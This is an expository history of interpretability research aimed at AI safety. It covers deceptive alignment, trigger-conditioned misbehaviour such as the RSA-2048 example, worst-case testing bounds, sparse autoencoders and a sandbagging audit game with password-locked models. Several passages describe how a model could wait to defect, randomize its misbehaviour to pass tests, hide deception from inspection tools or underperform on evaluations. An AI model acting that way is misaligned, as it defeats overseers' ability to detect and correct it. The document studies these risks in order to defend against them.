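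That mismatch resembles the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, and a tester could expose it by disconnecting the lamp. Deceptive alignment is harder to expose. In this hypothetical case, the model has learned both what its developers are training it to do and that it will be modified in training if it does badly. If it has a different objective, being modified would interfere with that objective, so it has a reason to behave as the developers want until it no longer risks modification.

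The paper's example is a robot on a 3×3 grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of its five runs as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the developers modify it so that it always goes to A afterwards. They make no changes after those two runs. A robot that goes to B straight away gets there once, while one that goes to A twice and then switches gets there three times. With $K$ runs after training, the totals are 1 and $K$, so the robot does better by waiting whenever it expects more than one run without correction.

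All of this requires three conditions. The model's objective has to extend past the next change to its parameters, since otherwise that change doesn't affect the objective and the model will pursue it now. The model has to represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and at least partly represent what that objective is. And it has to predict that the threat of modification will end, either because training stops or because of something the model does, since it gains nothing by waiting if correction continues forever.

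*Risks from Learned Optimization* does not claim that any existing system met these conditions, and it describes as speculative its analysis of how likely they are to produce deception. One argument that deception is likely is that many objectives fit the training data and most of them are not the intended one. Once a model with one of these objectives behaves perfectly for strategic reasons, training puts little pressure on its objective, which may then stay the same. One argument against is that watching for chances to defect takes computation that an honest model could use for its task, although the paper suggests that the extra computation may be small on complex tasks.

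The paper mentions that developers could in principle select models by their internals as well as their behaviour, but says that transparency methods were then too limited for this. It also raises the concern that the selection process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them, a requirement that the explanation methods from 2016 and 2017 did not have to meet.

### Acceptable on average and acceptable always

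In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a system that fails rarely, or only in unfamiliar conditions, may still do irreversible damage. Since it would be hopeless to demand that a model never make a mistake, he asked for a weaker standard, which he called acceptable behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, sets out two requirements for defining this standard. Developers should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average, and requiring a model always to behave acceptably should not make training much harder.

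An honest mistake therefore counts as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything useful. A medical model that misreads a scan has behaved acceptably, while one that deliberately hides a diagnosis has not. With $r$ for how useful an output is and $a$ for whether it is acceptable (1 if so, 0 if not), the combined demand is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[r(x,f_\theta(x))\big]\ \text{is high},\qquad a(x,f_\theta(x))=1\ \text{for every } x\in S.$$

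The first part is about the usual inputs $D$, and the second is a worst-case claim about a stated set $S$. A developer might try to get both by penalising unacceptable outputs in training. Hubinger points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds if the deployment inputs differ from the training inputs.

Even when the inputs do not differ, testing supports less than one might expect. Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably with some unknown probability $p$ each time, independently of the other times. Before testing, he treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance of $m$ acceptable trials in a row is $p^m$, so after seeing them the probability density for $p$ becomes $(m+1)p^m$ (the factor $m+1$ makes it integrate to 1). The chance that the next $n$ uses are all acceptable is then

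$$\int_0^1 p^n\,(m+1)\,p^m\,dp=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1},$$

and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is $10^9/(10^6+10^9+1)$, or about 99.9%. With a billion tests and a million uses, it is about 0.1%. The developer is fairly safe only if the tests greatly outnumber the uses, a condition Hubinger calls hard to satisfy. He finds the guarantee improves significantly if one unacceptable act is tolerable and only several would be a disaster.

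The 99.9% depends heavily on the starting assumption. Treating all values of $p$ as equally plausible gives no weight to the possibility that $p$ is exactly 1, meaning that the model never fails. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and spreads the other 50% evenly. After a million clean tests, her estimate of the chance of a failure in a billion uses is

$$\frac{n}{(m+2)(m+n+1)},$$

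or about one in a million. She would need some reason for starting at 50%, though, and the tests can't supply it. Knowledge of how the model works might.

The calculation also assumes that tests and real uses are alike, and a deceptive model could make this false. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. A model could behave acceptably unless its input contains those primes. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers, but testers can't produce the input without factoring RSA-2048, which is very hard. The primes may well appear in the news one day, while the model is in use. A model trained on web text could use the date as a simpler condition, although testers could fake a date.

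Let $C$ be the hypothesis that a model misbehaves only under such a condition, and $H$ the hypothesis that it never misbehaves. Both predict that every test will be clean, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(C\mid m\text{ clean tests})}{P(H\mid m\text{ clean tests})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(H)}\times\frac{1}{1}.$$

The ratio is the same after ten tests as after a million. This can happen even if the trials don't influence one another, because the assumption that $p$ is the same in testing and in use is false.

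Making tests and uses indistinguishable would restore the assumption but not remove the risk. A model that couldn't tell them apart might misbehave at random in case it was already in use. If it gains only by passing all $m$ tests and then misbehaving at least once in $n$ uses, its best strategy is to behave well each time with the probability $p$ that maximises $p^m(1-p^n)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^n=m/(m+n)$. Once it has passed the tests, its chance of misbehaving at least once in the $n$ uses is $n/(m+n)$, almost exactly the earlier figure.

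Christiano argued that looking inside a model could help where tests fail. A model trained in the usual way becomes competent at something only if training exercises the parts that do it. So if a model is going to misbehave in a calculated way, the parts it will use must already be running on ordinary training data, probably along with a check for whether it is the right moment to misbehave. An inspector might find that check without knowing which input would satisfy it. Christiano cautioned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. It also covers only failures that take intelligence, not errors such as a classifier mistaking a husky for a wolf.

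Hubinger also proposed a matching form of training, in which an adversary only describes a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer estimates whether the model would misbehave in it. He thought its success would probably depend on how good the overseer's transparency tools were, and on whether they still worked on a model that was trying to deceive them.

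### Olah's case for looking inside

Chris Olah, who had worked on the 2018 displays, was by then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger described Olah's views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after much discussion with him, but says the whole post is his own interpretation of them. The post lists four ways interpretability could help make very advanced AI safe, in Olah's order of importance.

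The first use of interpretability is auditing. Before releasing a model, developers would use every tool they have to check what it has learned. If they found something dangerous, they could discard the model and train another. The second is deliberate design, or improving models by understanding why they work instead of by trial and error. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have never seen anyone analyse a bridge's structure may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. The third is the 2018 idea of giving a model feedback on its reasoning. The fourth is what Olah called microscope AI. People would train a model only to predict data and then study what it had learned, so the model itself would never act in the world. Olah doubted that this approach could compete with systems that act.

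Olah's team measured progress on auditing by playing what it called the auditing game. One researcher modifies a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher gets only the modified network and has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. This test is stricter than the ones Adebayo and colleagues later gave saliency maps, because the player has to find and describe the flaw, whereas they asked whether a map revealed the one flaw they had planted. Hubinger reports no results from these games.

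The post says auditing should help quite a lot as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing, the most important of Olah's uses, was therefore meant for ordinary mismatches such as the lamp and the button. He did not promise that it would work for deceptive alignment, even though deceptive alignment provides the strongest argument for looking inside a model at all.

Olah was unusual among safety researchers in thinking that very thorough interpretability was possible. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. The evidence at the time came from image classifiers. He had noticed that the more capable ones often had clearer concepts inside them, as InceptionV1 did compared with the earlier AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts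 might still be clear but alien to people.

### From explaining a part to ruling something out

In 2022 Hubinger divided the work ahead into eight levels, and the main division between them shows how much the newer goals ask for. He calls it best-case transparency when a researcher picks some part of a model and explains it, and worst-case transparency when a researcher can answer a question about the whole model. With $c$ for a part of the model $M$, the two kinds of claim look like this:

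$$\text{best-case: } c_{17}\text{ copies earlier text},\qquad \text{worst-case: no } c\in M\text{ plans to deceive}.$$

The explanation of induction heads is a best-case result. A thousand such results would not establish the worst-case claim, because the planning might be in a part that nobody has explained, or in the way several explained parts interact. (This is a different sense of "worst-case" from Christiano's, which concerns every input. The two are connected, because showing that a model has no machinery for deception would be one way to rule out deceptive behaviour on every input.)

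| Level | What the tools can do | Does it have to work on a deceptive model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model | No |
| 2 | Explain how those parts develop in training | No |
| 3 | Keep giving correct explanations when developers train the model on the tools' output | No |
| 4 | Tell whether a given property exists anywhere in the model | No |
| 5 | Explain how such properties develop in training | No |
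| 6 | Keep detecting such properties when developers train against them | No |
| 7 | Detect such properties and explain how they developed | Yes |
| 8 | Train them away | Yes |

Hubinger said there had been essentially no progress on level 3, which addresses the 2018 warning about fooling the interface. He also pointed out that level 4 tools give reliable answers about models that are not deceptive, but someone with only those tools can't tell whether a model is deceptive, so they don't know whether to trust the answers.

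Hubinger suggested getting round this by finding something that deception requires and stopping it from developing. For example, a model that never plans far ahead might have no reason to behave well now for a later benefit. Tools at level 6 could then be enough. Limiting planning would work only if deception requires long-range planning, and Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

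### Nanda's list and Amodei's essay

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects the arguments that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at the AI company Anthropic, had heard. He gives 19 reasons why mechanistic interpretability might reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and credits several to Hubinger's post on Olah. The table below sorts the reasons by whom they would help most directly. Some could go in more than one row.

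| Who benefits most directly | Reasons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developers training or checking a model | Auditing a finished model; auditing it for deception; giving better human feedback; checking models that help to train other models; putting interpretability tools into the training objective; training AIs to interpret other AIs; intervening during training; getting a model to reveal what it knows | 8 |
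| Researchers studying models and their risks | Speeding up alignment research; predicting future systems; finding evidence for or against feared failures; forecasting sudden jumps; two ways of changing the culture of machine learning | 6 |
| Rival developers, regulators and others who want to check on developers | Cooperation between developers who can inspect each other's systems; norms about checking a model before release; better regulation | 3 |
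| People who want the knowledge inside a model | Microscope AI | 1 |
| Nobody in particular | Understanding a black box is bound to help somehow | 1 |

Fourteen of Nanda's 19 reasons serve developers or researchers. None is about helping a doctor decide whether to believe a prediction or telling rejected applicants why they were rejected. Lipton's list is sharply different, but Lipton asked what people wanted from interpretability, while Nanda asked how it could prevent a catastrophe. Nanda's list shows that new goals existed by 2022, but not that anyone had given up the old ones.

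Nanda also asked a small discussion group to rate the reasons. Speeding up alignment research came first, followed by auditing for deception and auditing a finished model. Better regulation and cooperation between developers came last. He warns readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously.

The group disagreed about whether to use the tools during training or only afterwards. Nanda favoured using them to audit a finished model, because making them part of training might break them. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so even one that deceives perfectly in its outputs might be easy to catch. He writes that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to hide a deceptive thought from them. Others thought a model might hide its deception by preparing harmless-looking habits in advance that lead to bad actions later, then following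 them without any deceptive thought at the time. They preferred to use the tools during training, while a deceptive model would still be too unsophisticated to fool them, so that a sophisticated deceiver would never develop.

By 2025 three newer goals were prominent in the public plans of Anthropic, a large AI company: finding hidden aims, covering every input and listing dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how models work. He says that watching a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find deception. He also says that people can find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) only by trial, but that if they could see inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge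 the model has.

He hopes for something like a brain scan, a check-up that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He cites two signs of progress, a catalogue of 30 million features from one Anthropic model and an exercise in which several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted. Anthropic's goal, he writes, is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He himself would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. That is at least three years after Anthropic's target, though detecting "most model problems" may be a lower standard.

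Amodei agrees with Nanda about training with interpretability tools. He compares interpretability to a test set, which is useful only if developers keep it out of training. If developers trained a production model on what the tools show, the tools would no longer provide an independent check, and even repeatedly using the results to adjust training would slowly leak information. The 2018 proposal to give models feedback on their reasoning therefore conflicts with the plan to use the same tools for auditing.

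Amodei conceded that nobody had yet found solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. He also kept several older goals, such as meeting the legal requirement that lenders be able to explain mortgage decisions, which rules out opaque models, and helping scientists understand the patterns that models find in DNA.

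### A new community alongside the old one

These documents come from a small group of people who knew one another. In 2018 Olah and colleagues thanked Christiano and Amodei for conversations about interpretability and safety. Christiano then guided Hubinger's work, Hubinger wrote up Olah's views, and Nanda drew on Hubinger. The documents' agreement is therefore weak evidence of what interpretability researchers in general wanted.

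Saphra and Wiegreffe's history suggests that the goals changed partly because new people arrived. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", first using it publicly in 2020, to set his work apart from saliency maps, which were meeting growing scepticism. His work was new in image research, but when it moved to language models, it entered a field where others had been publishing on the inner workings of networks since at least 2016 and had run a popular workshop since 2018. The newcomers often had no background in language processing or even in machine learning. Many came because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs and forums or at invitation-only workshops, and many established researchers didn't know they existed. Charities linked to effective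 altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, gave the newcomers millions of dollars in grants.

Their methods largely continued what the older community had been doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the difference as cultural, and report that established researchers later began calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and money were going to work with that label. Counting papers labelled "mechanistic" could therefore overestimate how many people had changed their goals. *Unboxing the Black Box* seems to oversimplify when it describes the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the older community mainly studied how networks represent language, and the two communities' shared motives were curiosity, social responsibility and a wish for better tools.

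The newer goals spread beyond the original group. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that mechanistic interpretability could help researchers find and alter a model's representations of concepts such as deception or malice. It also suggests that the method could contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some use. Barez and colleagues open their survey by arguing that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures like deceptive alignment, an idea that was speculative in 2019 but had become part of a standard argument for the field by 2026.

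The older goals persist in explainable AI, the usual name for research on explaining decisions to the people who use them or are subject to them. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) still gives trust, accountability, transparency and the discovery of bias as reasons for explaining decisions, and calls such explanation practically indispensable for companies that use AI.

EU law now also requires organisations to explain some AI-based decisions to the people they affect. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data-protection regulation created no binding right to an explanation, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act now does. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), this right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. It applies when a decision has legal or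 similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This wording does not require an account of how the model works internally.

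Legislators added Article 86 late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which applies it to credit scoring. The paper treats explanation as a way to protect citizens and argues that existing methods of generating explanations are inadequate for this. It calls for a broader idea of explanation that includes whether the decision was justified. A complete map of a credit model's circuits would show how the model reached a score, but not whether the lender should have relied on it.

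Researchers are also applying older goals to the newer systems. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether the explanations that language models give for decisions differ between demographic groups. For example, a rejected applicant from one group might get a less informative explanation than an applicant from another. The method compares only the explanations, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the model.

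## Listing what a model contains and can do, 2020 to 2026

A worst-case claim of Hubinger's kind, such as that no part of a model plans to deceive, requires a complete list of the model's parts. By 2020 Olah and his colleagues were breaking image classifiers down into features, such as "curve" or "dog head", and circuits, which are groups of connected features that compute something together. Olah (2023) recalls in *Interpretability Dreams* that, for a small enough circuit, a statement about its behaviour becomes a question of mathematical reasoning. But such a statement covers very little of what the model does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested how one might get from statements about small circuits to a claim about the whole model.

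### A claim about every feature

Their idea is that if researchers could list every feature in a network, they could check a claim against each entry. They want to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. The simplest claim of this kind would be that no feature on the list represents deceptive behaviour, but Elhage and colleagues say this isn't quite what they want. A model that represents the world will also represent the unpleasant things people do in it. They suggest a subtler claim, that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. Write $F$ for the full list, $D$ for the features that represent deception, and $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ for the circuits in question. The claim is then

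$$\text{for every } f\in F:\quad f\in D\ \Rightarrow\ f\notin X\cup Y\cup Z.$$

When a model reads a detective novel, a feature for lying ought to help it predict what the murderer will tell the police. The same feature would be alarming in a circuit that composes the model's reports to its developers. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor needs the list of the model's features, a reliable way to recognise the deception features on it, and a map of the circuits. The auditor also has to know which circuits matter, which Elhage and colleagues leave unspecified as $X$, $Y$ and $Z$.

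Someone reading through a list might also find a problem that nobody had thought to look for. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps did worst on problems of this kind.

Olah repeated the proposal in 2023 and called it vague and highly speculative. He wrote that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over" if researchers could solve both superposition and the problem of scale. Language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, so nobody could read the list entry by entry. He hoped that features would come in families, such as "word X in language Y", which a person could read as a table. Other AI systems could also read the list, but the auditors would then have to trust one model's assessment of another.

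### Why the neurons are not the list

If every neuron responded to exactly one feature, a list of neurons would do. Some neurons in image classifiers come close to this, but in large language models such neurons seem to be rare. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They showed it in small networks that squeeze $n$ feature values $x$ into $m<n$ numbers $h$ and then try to recover them:

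$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b),\qquad L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. Let $W=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$, so that $h=x_1-x_2$. If $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0$, the neuron's value is $0.8$ and the network recovers both features correctly. If the values are swapped, the neuron's value is $-0.8$ and the network again recovers both. The network fails only when both features are active at once. If both are $0.8$, for example, the neuron's value is zero and the network recovers neither. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only one in 10,000 inputs on average, so storing the second feature rarely causes an error.

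When features were active most of the time, the trained networks represented only the $m$ most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in other arrangements.

This example also shows why researchers can't find the features one at a time. Without superposition, they could identify one feature's direction, subtract it from the activations and look for the next feature in what remained. Here, subtracting the first feature's direction also removes the second feature, leaving nothing. Researchers also can't tell from the neuron's value which features are present, because a value of $0.3$ could come from $x_1=0.3$ alone or from $x_1=0.8$ with $x_2=0.5$.

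These networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real ones. They considered preventing superposition by adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$ on the activations during training, but expected this to make a model with the same number of neurons considerably worse. The alternative was to train a model normally and find its feature directions afterwards.

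### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for doing this. It's a small network that learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+c_i).$$

Here $f_i(h)$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active, and training adjusts $b$, $d_i$, $e_i$ and $c_i$ to minimise the average of

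$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to copy $h$ with few active entries. The objective does not measure whether the model itself uses these directions. A concept that appears once in a billion words adds almost nothing to the average, so training is unlikely to give it an entry.

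In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of the model. Many entries were easy to interpret. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries had been trained only on activations from text.

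Some entries were related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and security holes in code. When the researchers forced an entry for scam emails to a high value, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. This is evidence that the entry affects the model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the existence of such entries alone, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. Elhage and colleagues had given the same warning two years earlier.

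The dictionaries were far from complete. In a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million working entries, so the 30 million features that Amodei cited in 2025 probably include many that never became active. Some of these might represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

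Templeton and colleagues also looked for concepts they knew the model had. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Rarity explained much of what was missing. A concept had an even chance of having its own entry when it made up roughly one part in $N$ of the training text, where $N$ is the number of working entries. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working entries for an even chance. The researchers thought that finding every feature in every layer would probably take much more computation than training the model had.

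So what does an auditor learn from searching a dictionary and finding nothing? Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model holds some dangerous concept, and that the dictionary would contain the concept 60% of the time if the model held it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{held}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{0.10\times0.40}{0.10\times0.40+0.90\times1}\approx 4\%.$$

The search has cut her estimate by more than half, to 4%, but that is still far from a guarantee. The 60% figure is also generous, because people often write about London boroughs. If a rare laboratory technique has a 10% chance of getting an entry, failing to find one lowers her estimate only from 10% to 9.1%.

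She could train a second dictionary. If it missed concepts independently of the first, two empty searches would lower her estimate to about 1.7%. The evidence for such independence is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 entries for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. A second dictionary may therefore catch some of what the first one missed. But *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that larger dictionaries mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that the misses overlap.

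The 30% figure is also a problem for the original proposal, because a claim about "every feature" requires one correct list, and the two training runs produced mostly different lists. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

A dictionary leaves out part of a model's activations, and that part can affect how well the model works. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the dictionary lacked whatever accounted for the difference. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the missing part from the original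 activations with a linear map, and they suspect that the rest may be different in kind.

By 2026 researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for leads to investigate, which doesn't require a complete list of what a model contains. Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind had made the method a lower priority in 2025.

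### Testing for abilities

Most developers look for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation might ask it to break into a practice network or to solve problems in virology. If the score is high enough, the developer adds safeguards or holds back the release. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that testers use to get the best performance out of the model. With $s(M,e)$ for the score of model $M$ under elicitation method $e$, and $E$ for the methods that the testers tried,

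$$\text{what } M \text{ can do}\ \ge\ \max_{e\in E}\, s(M,e).$$

Testing can show that a model has an ability, but it can't set an upper limit on what the model can do. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody found the right way to ask for it. Similarly, when an auditor finds no entry for a concept in a dictionary of the model's features, the model may lack the concept or the dictionary may have missed it.

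Someone also has to think of the tasks, and *Automated Capability Discovery* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) tried to automate this step. One language model invents tasks, tries them on another model and uses the results to choose what to try next. The method produced thousands of tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of broader areas of ability. It needs only the tested model's outputs, and it can find abilities that nobody had tested for. It will still miss any ability that the first model's tasks don't test or that the second model doesn't show.

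That last condition is the problem of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. To study it, researchers train models to hide an ability. A password-locked model does badly on some task unless its input contains a secret string, so its makers know what it can really do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few good answers recovered such abilities. The testers in those experiments did not have to work out which models were hiding something.

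### The UK sandbagging audit

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a game that added this difficulty. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two models were sandbagging, Cedar and Oak, both built from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Cedar imitated a much weaker Llama model on most tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions were indented with the usual four spaces instead of two.

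The other three were innocent but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a weak model, with extra layers that did nothing.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It gave each model that was not sandbagging a more than 90% chance of doing so, though Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence to meet the rules for winning. It gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, a 25% chance and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The second phase allowed fine-tuning and gave the team another 80 person-hours. The team now classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its correct answer on Oak, so it ended with two right out of five, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

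| Method | Access | Results on Cedar and Oak | False alarms and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; some suspicion of Oak | Baobab and Yew both looked suspicious |
| Prompting | Black-box | Oak gained 8 points on hacking; Cedar gained less than Yew | Even irrelevant prompts raised some innocent models' scores |
| Probes for deception | White-box | High readings for Cedar on many tasks; no useful signal for Oak | Baobab's double negatives set the probes off |
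| Fine-tuning on one solved example of the same task | White-box | Recovered Cedar's full ability; Oak gained about 35 points on hacking | Baobab gained 10 points on science questions |
| Fine-tuning on one example of a different task | White-box | Cedar gained 17 points on hacking from a science example; Oak gained nothing on hacking | The weak reference model gained 10 points on reasoning from a coding example |
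| Fine-tuning against refusals | White-box | No gains | No gains |
| Adding noise to the weights | White-box | Best score averaged 1.094 times the normal one on sandbagged tasks | 1.038 times on tasks where the models performed well |
| Sparse autoencoders | White-box | Entries for errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active | For the original Llama model, the most active entry was about refusing unethical requests |

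The two black-box methods misled the blue team because the red team had prepared for them. Cedar's mistakes were those of a real weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing incriminating. Innocent models also gave an automated reader many grounds for suspicion. For example, it flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. Prompting failed partly because different models respond to different prompts. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, but found no principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

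The probes were right about Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The team had trained them on the activations of models told to play an honest or a dishonest character, and couldn't be sure that they had picked up deception rather than something correlated with it. Olah similarly warns that a probe for dog heads may succeed on a layer that represents only snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog head very well.

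Fine-tuning on a single solved example worked best. The team used only one because more training might teach a model the task and make it look as if it had been hiding the ability all along. The size of the gain was still a poor guide to how much a model had been hiding. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but giving it its password raised the score by only 13. The team also ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking, so the 35-point gain comes from a later test, when everyone knew the answer. The results for noise and sparse autoencoders also come from after the answer was known.

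Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, because a developer who fine-tunes every model before testing doesn't need to know which ones were sandbagging. For now, they recommend training on examples of the same task used in the evaluation.

Following the recommendation requires correct answers, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training on other tasks is no substitute, as Oak showed. If testers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, a model could underperform so consistently that there is hardly anything to reward. The abilities of password-locked models may also be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. But such a model might have to think about how to underperform, and someone reading its reasoning could catch it. The experiment had one blue team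 and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, so it cannot give error rates for any of the methods.

The audit provides little evidence about whether a mechanistic method, in the narrow sense, would have done better, because nobody tried one. The researchers looked at which dictionary entries were most active in Cedar and Oak, but did not switch off the suspicious ones to see whether the scores rose. They suggest this as a next step. They disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

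### How developers placed their 2026 models

To put a model above a capability threshold, a developer needs to see it succeed, and a model can't fake a working exploit. A developer that puts a model below a threshold is claiming that the model lacks an ability, so it has to consider that the model may be pretending to be weak, as well as everything that went wrong in the audit. In 2026 developers made both kinds of decision.

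OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, has thresholds called High and Critical. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's July models, rated them High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. In August OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in its next model. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model lacked them.

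OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above the threshold based on automated benchmarks and expert-driven tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two unknown flaws during testing, and in expert-led tests it developed a chain of exploits against a hardened browser.

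OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol above the same threshold in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved and no model broke into a fully protected target. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement.

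Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (level CB-1) but not with novel ones (level CB-2). The main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. On AI research, Anthropic reports that the model is far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. External testers' findings were consistent with this.

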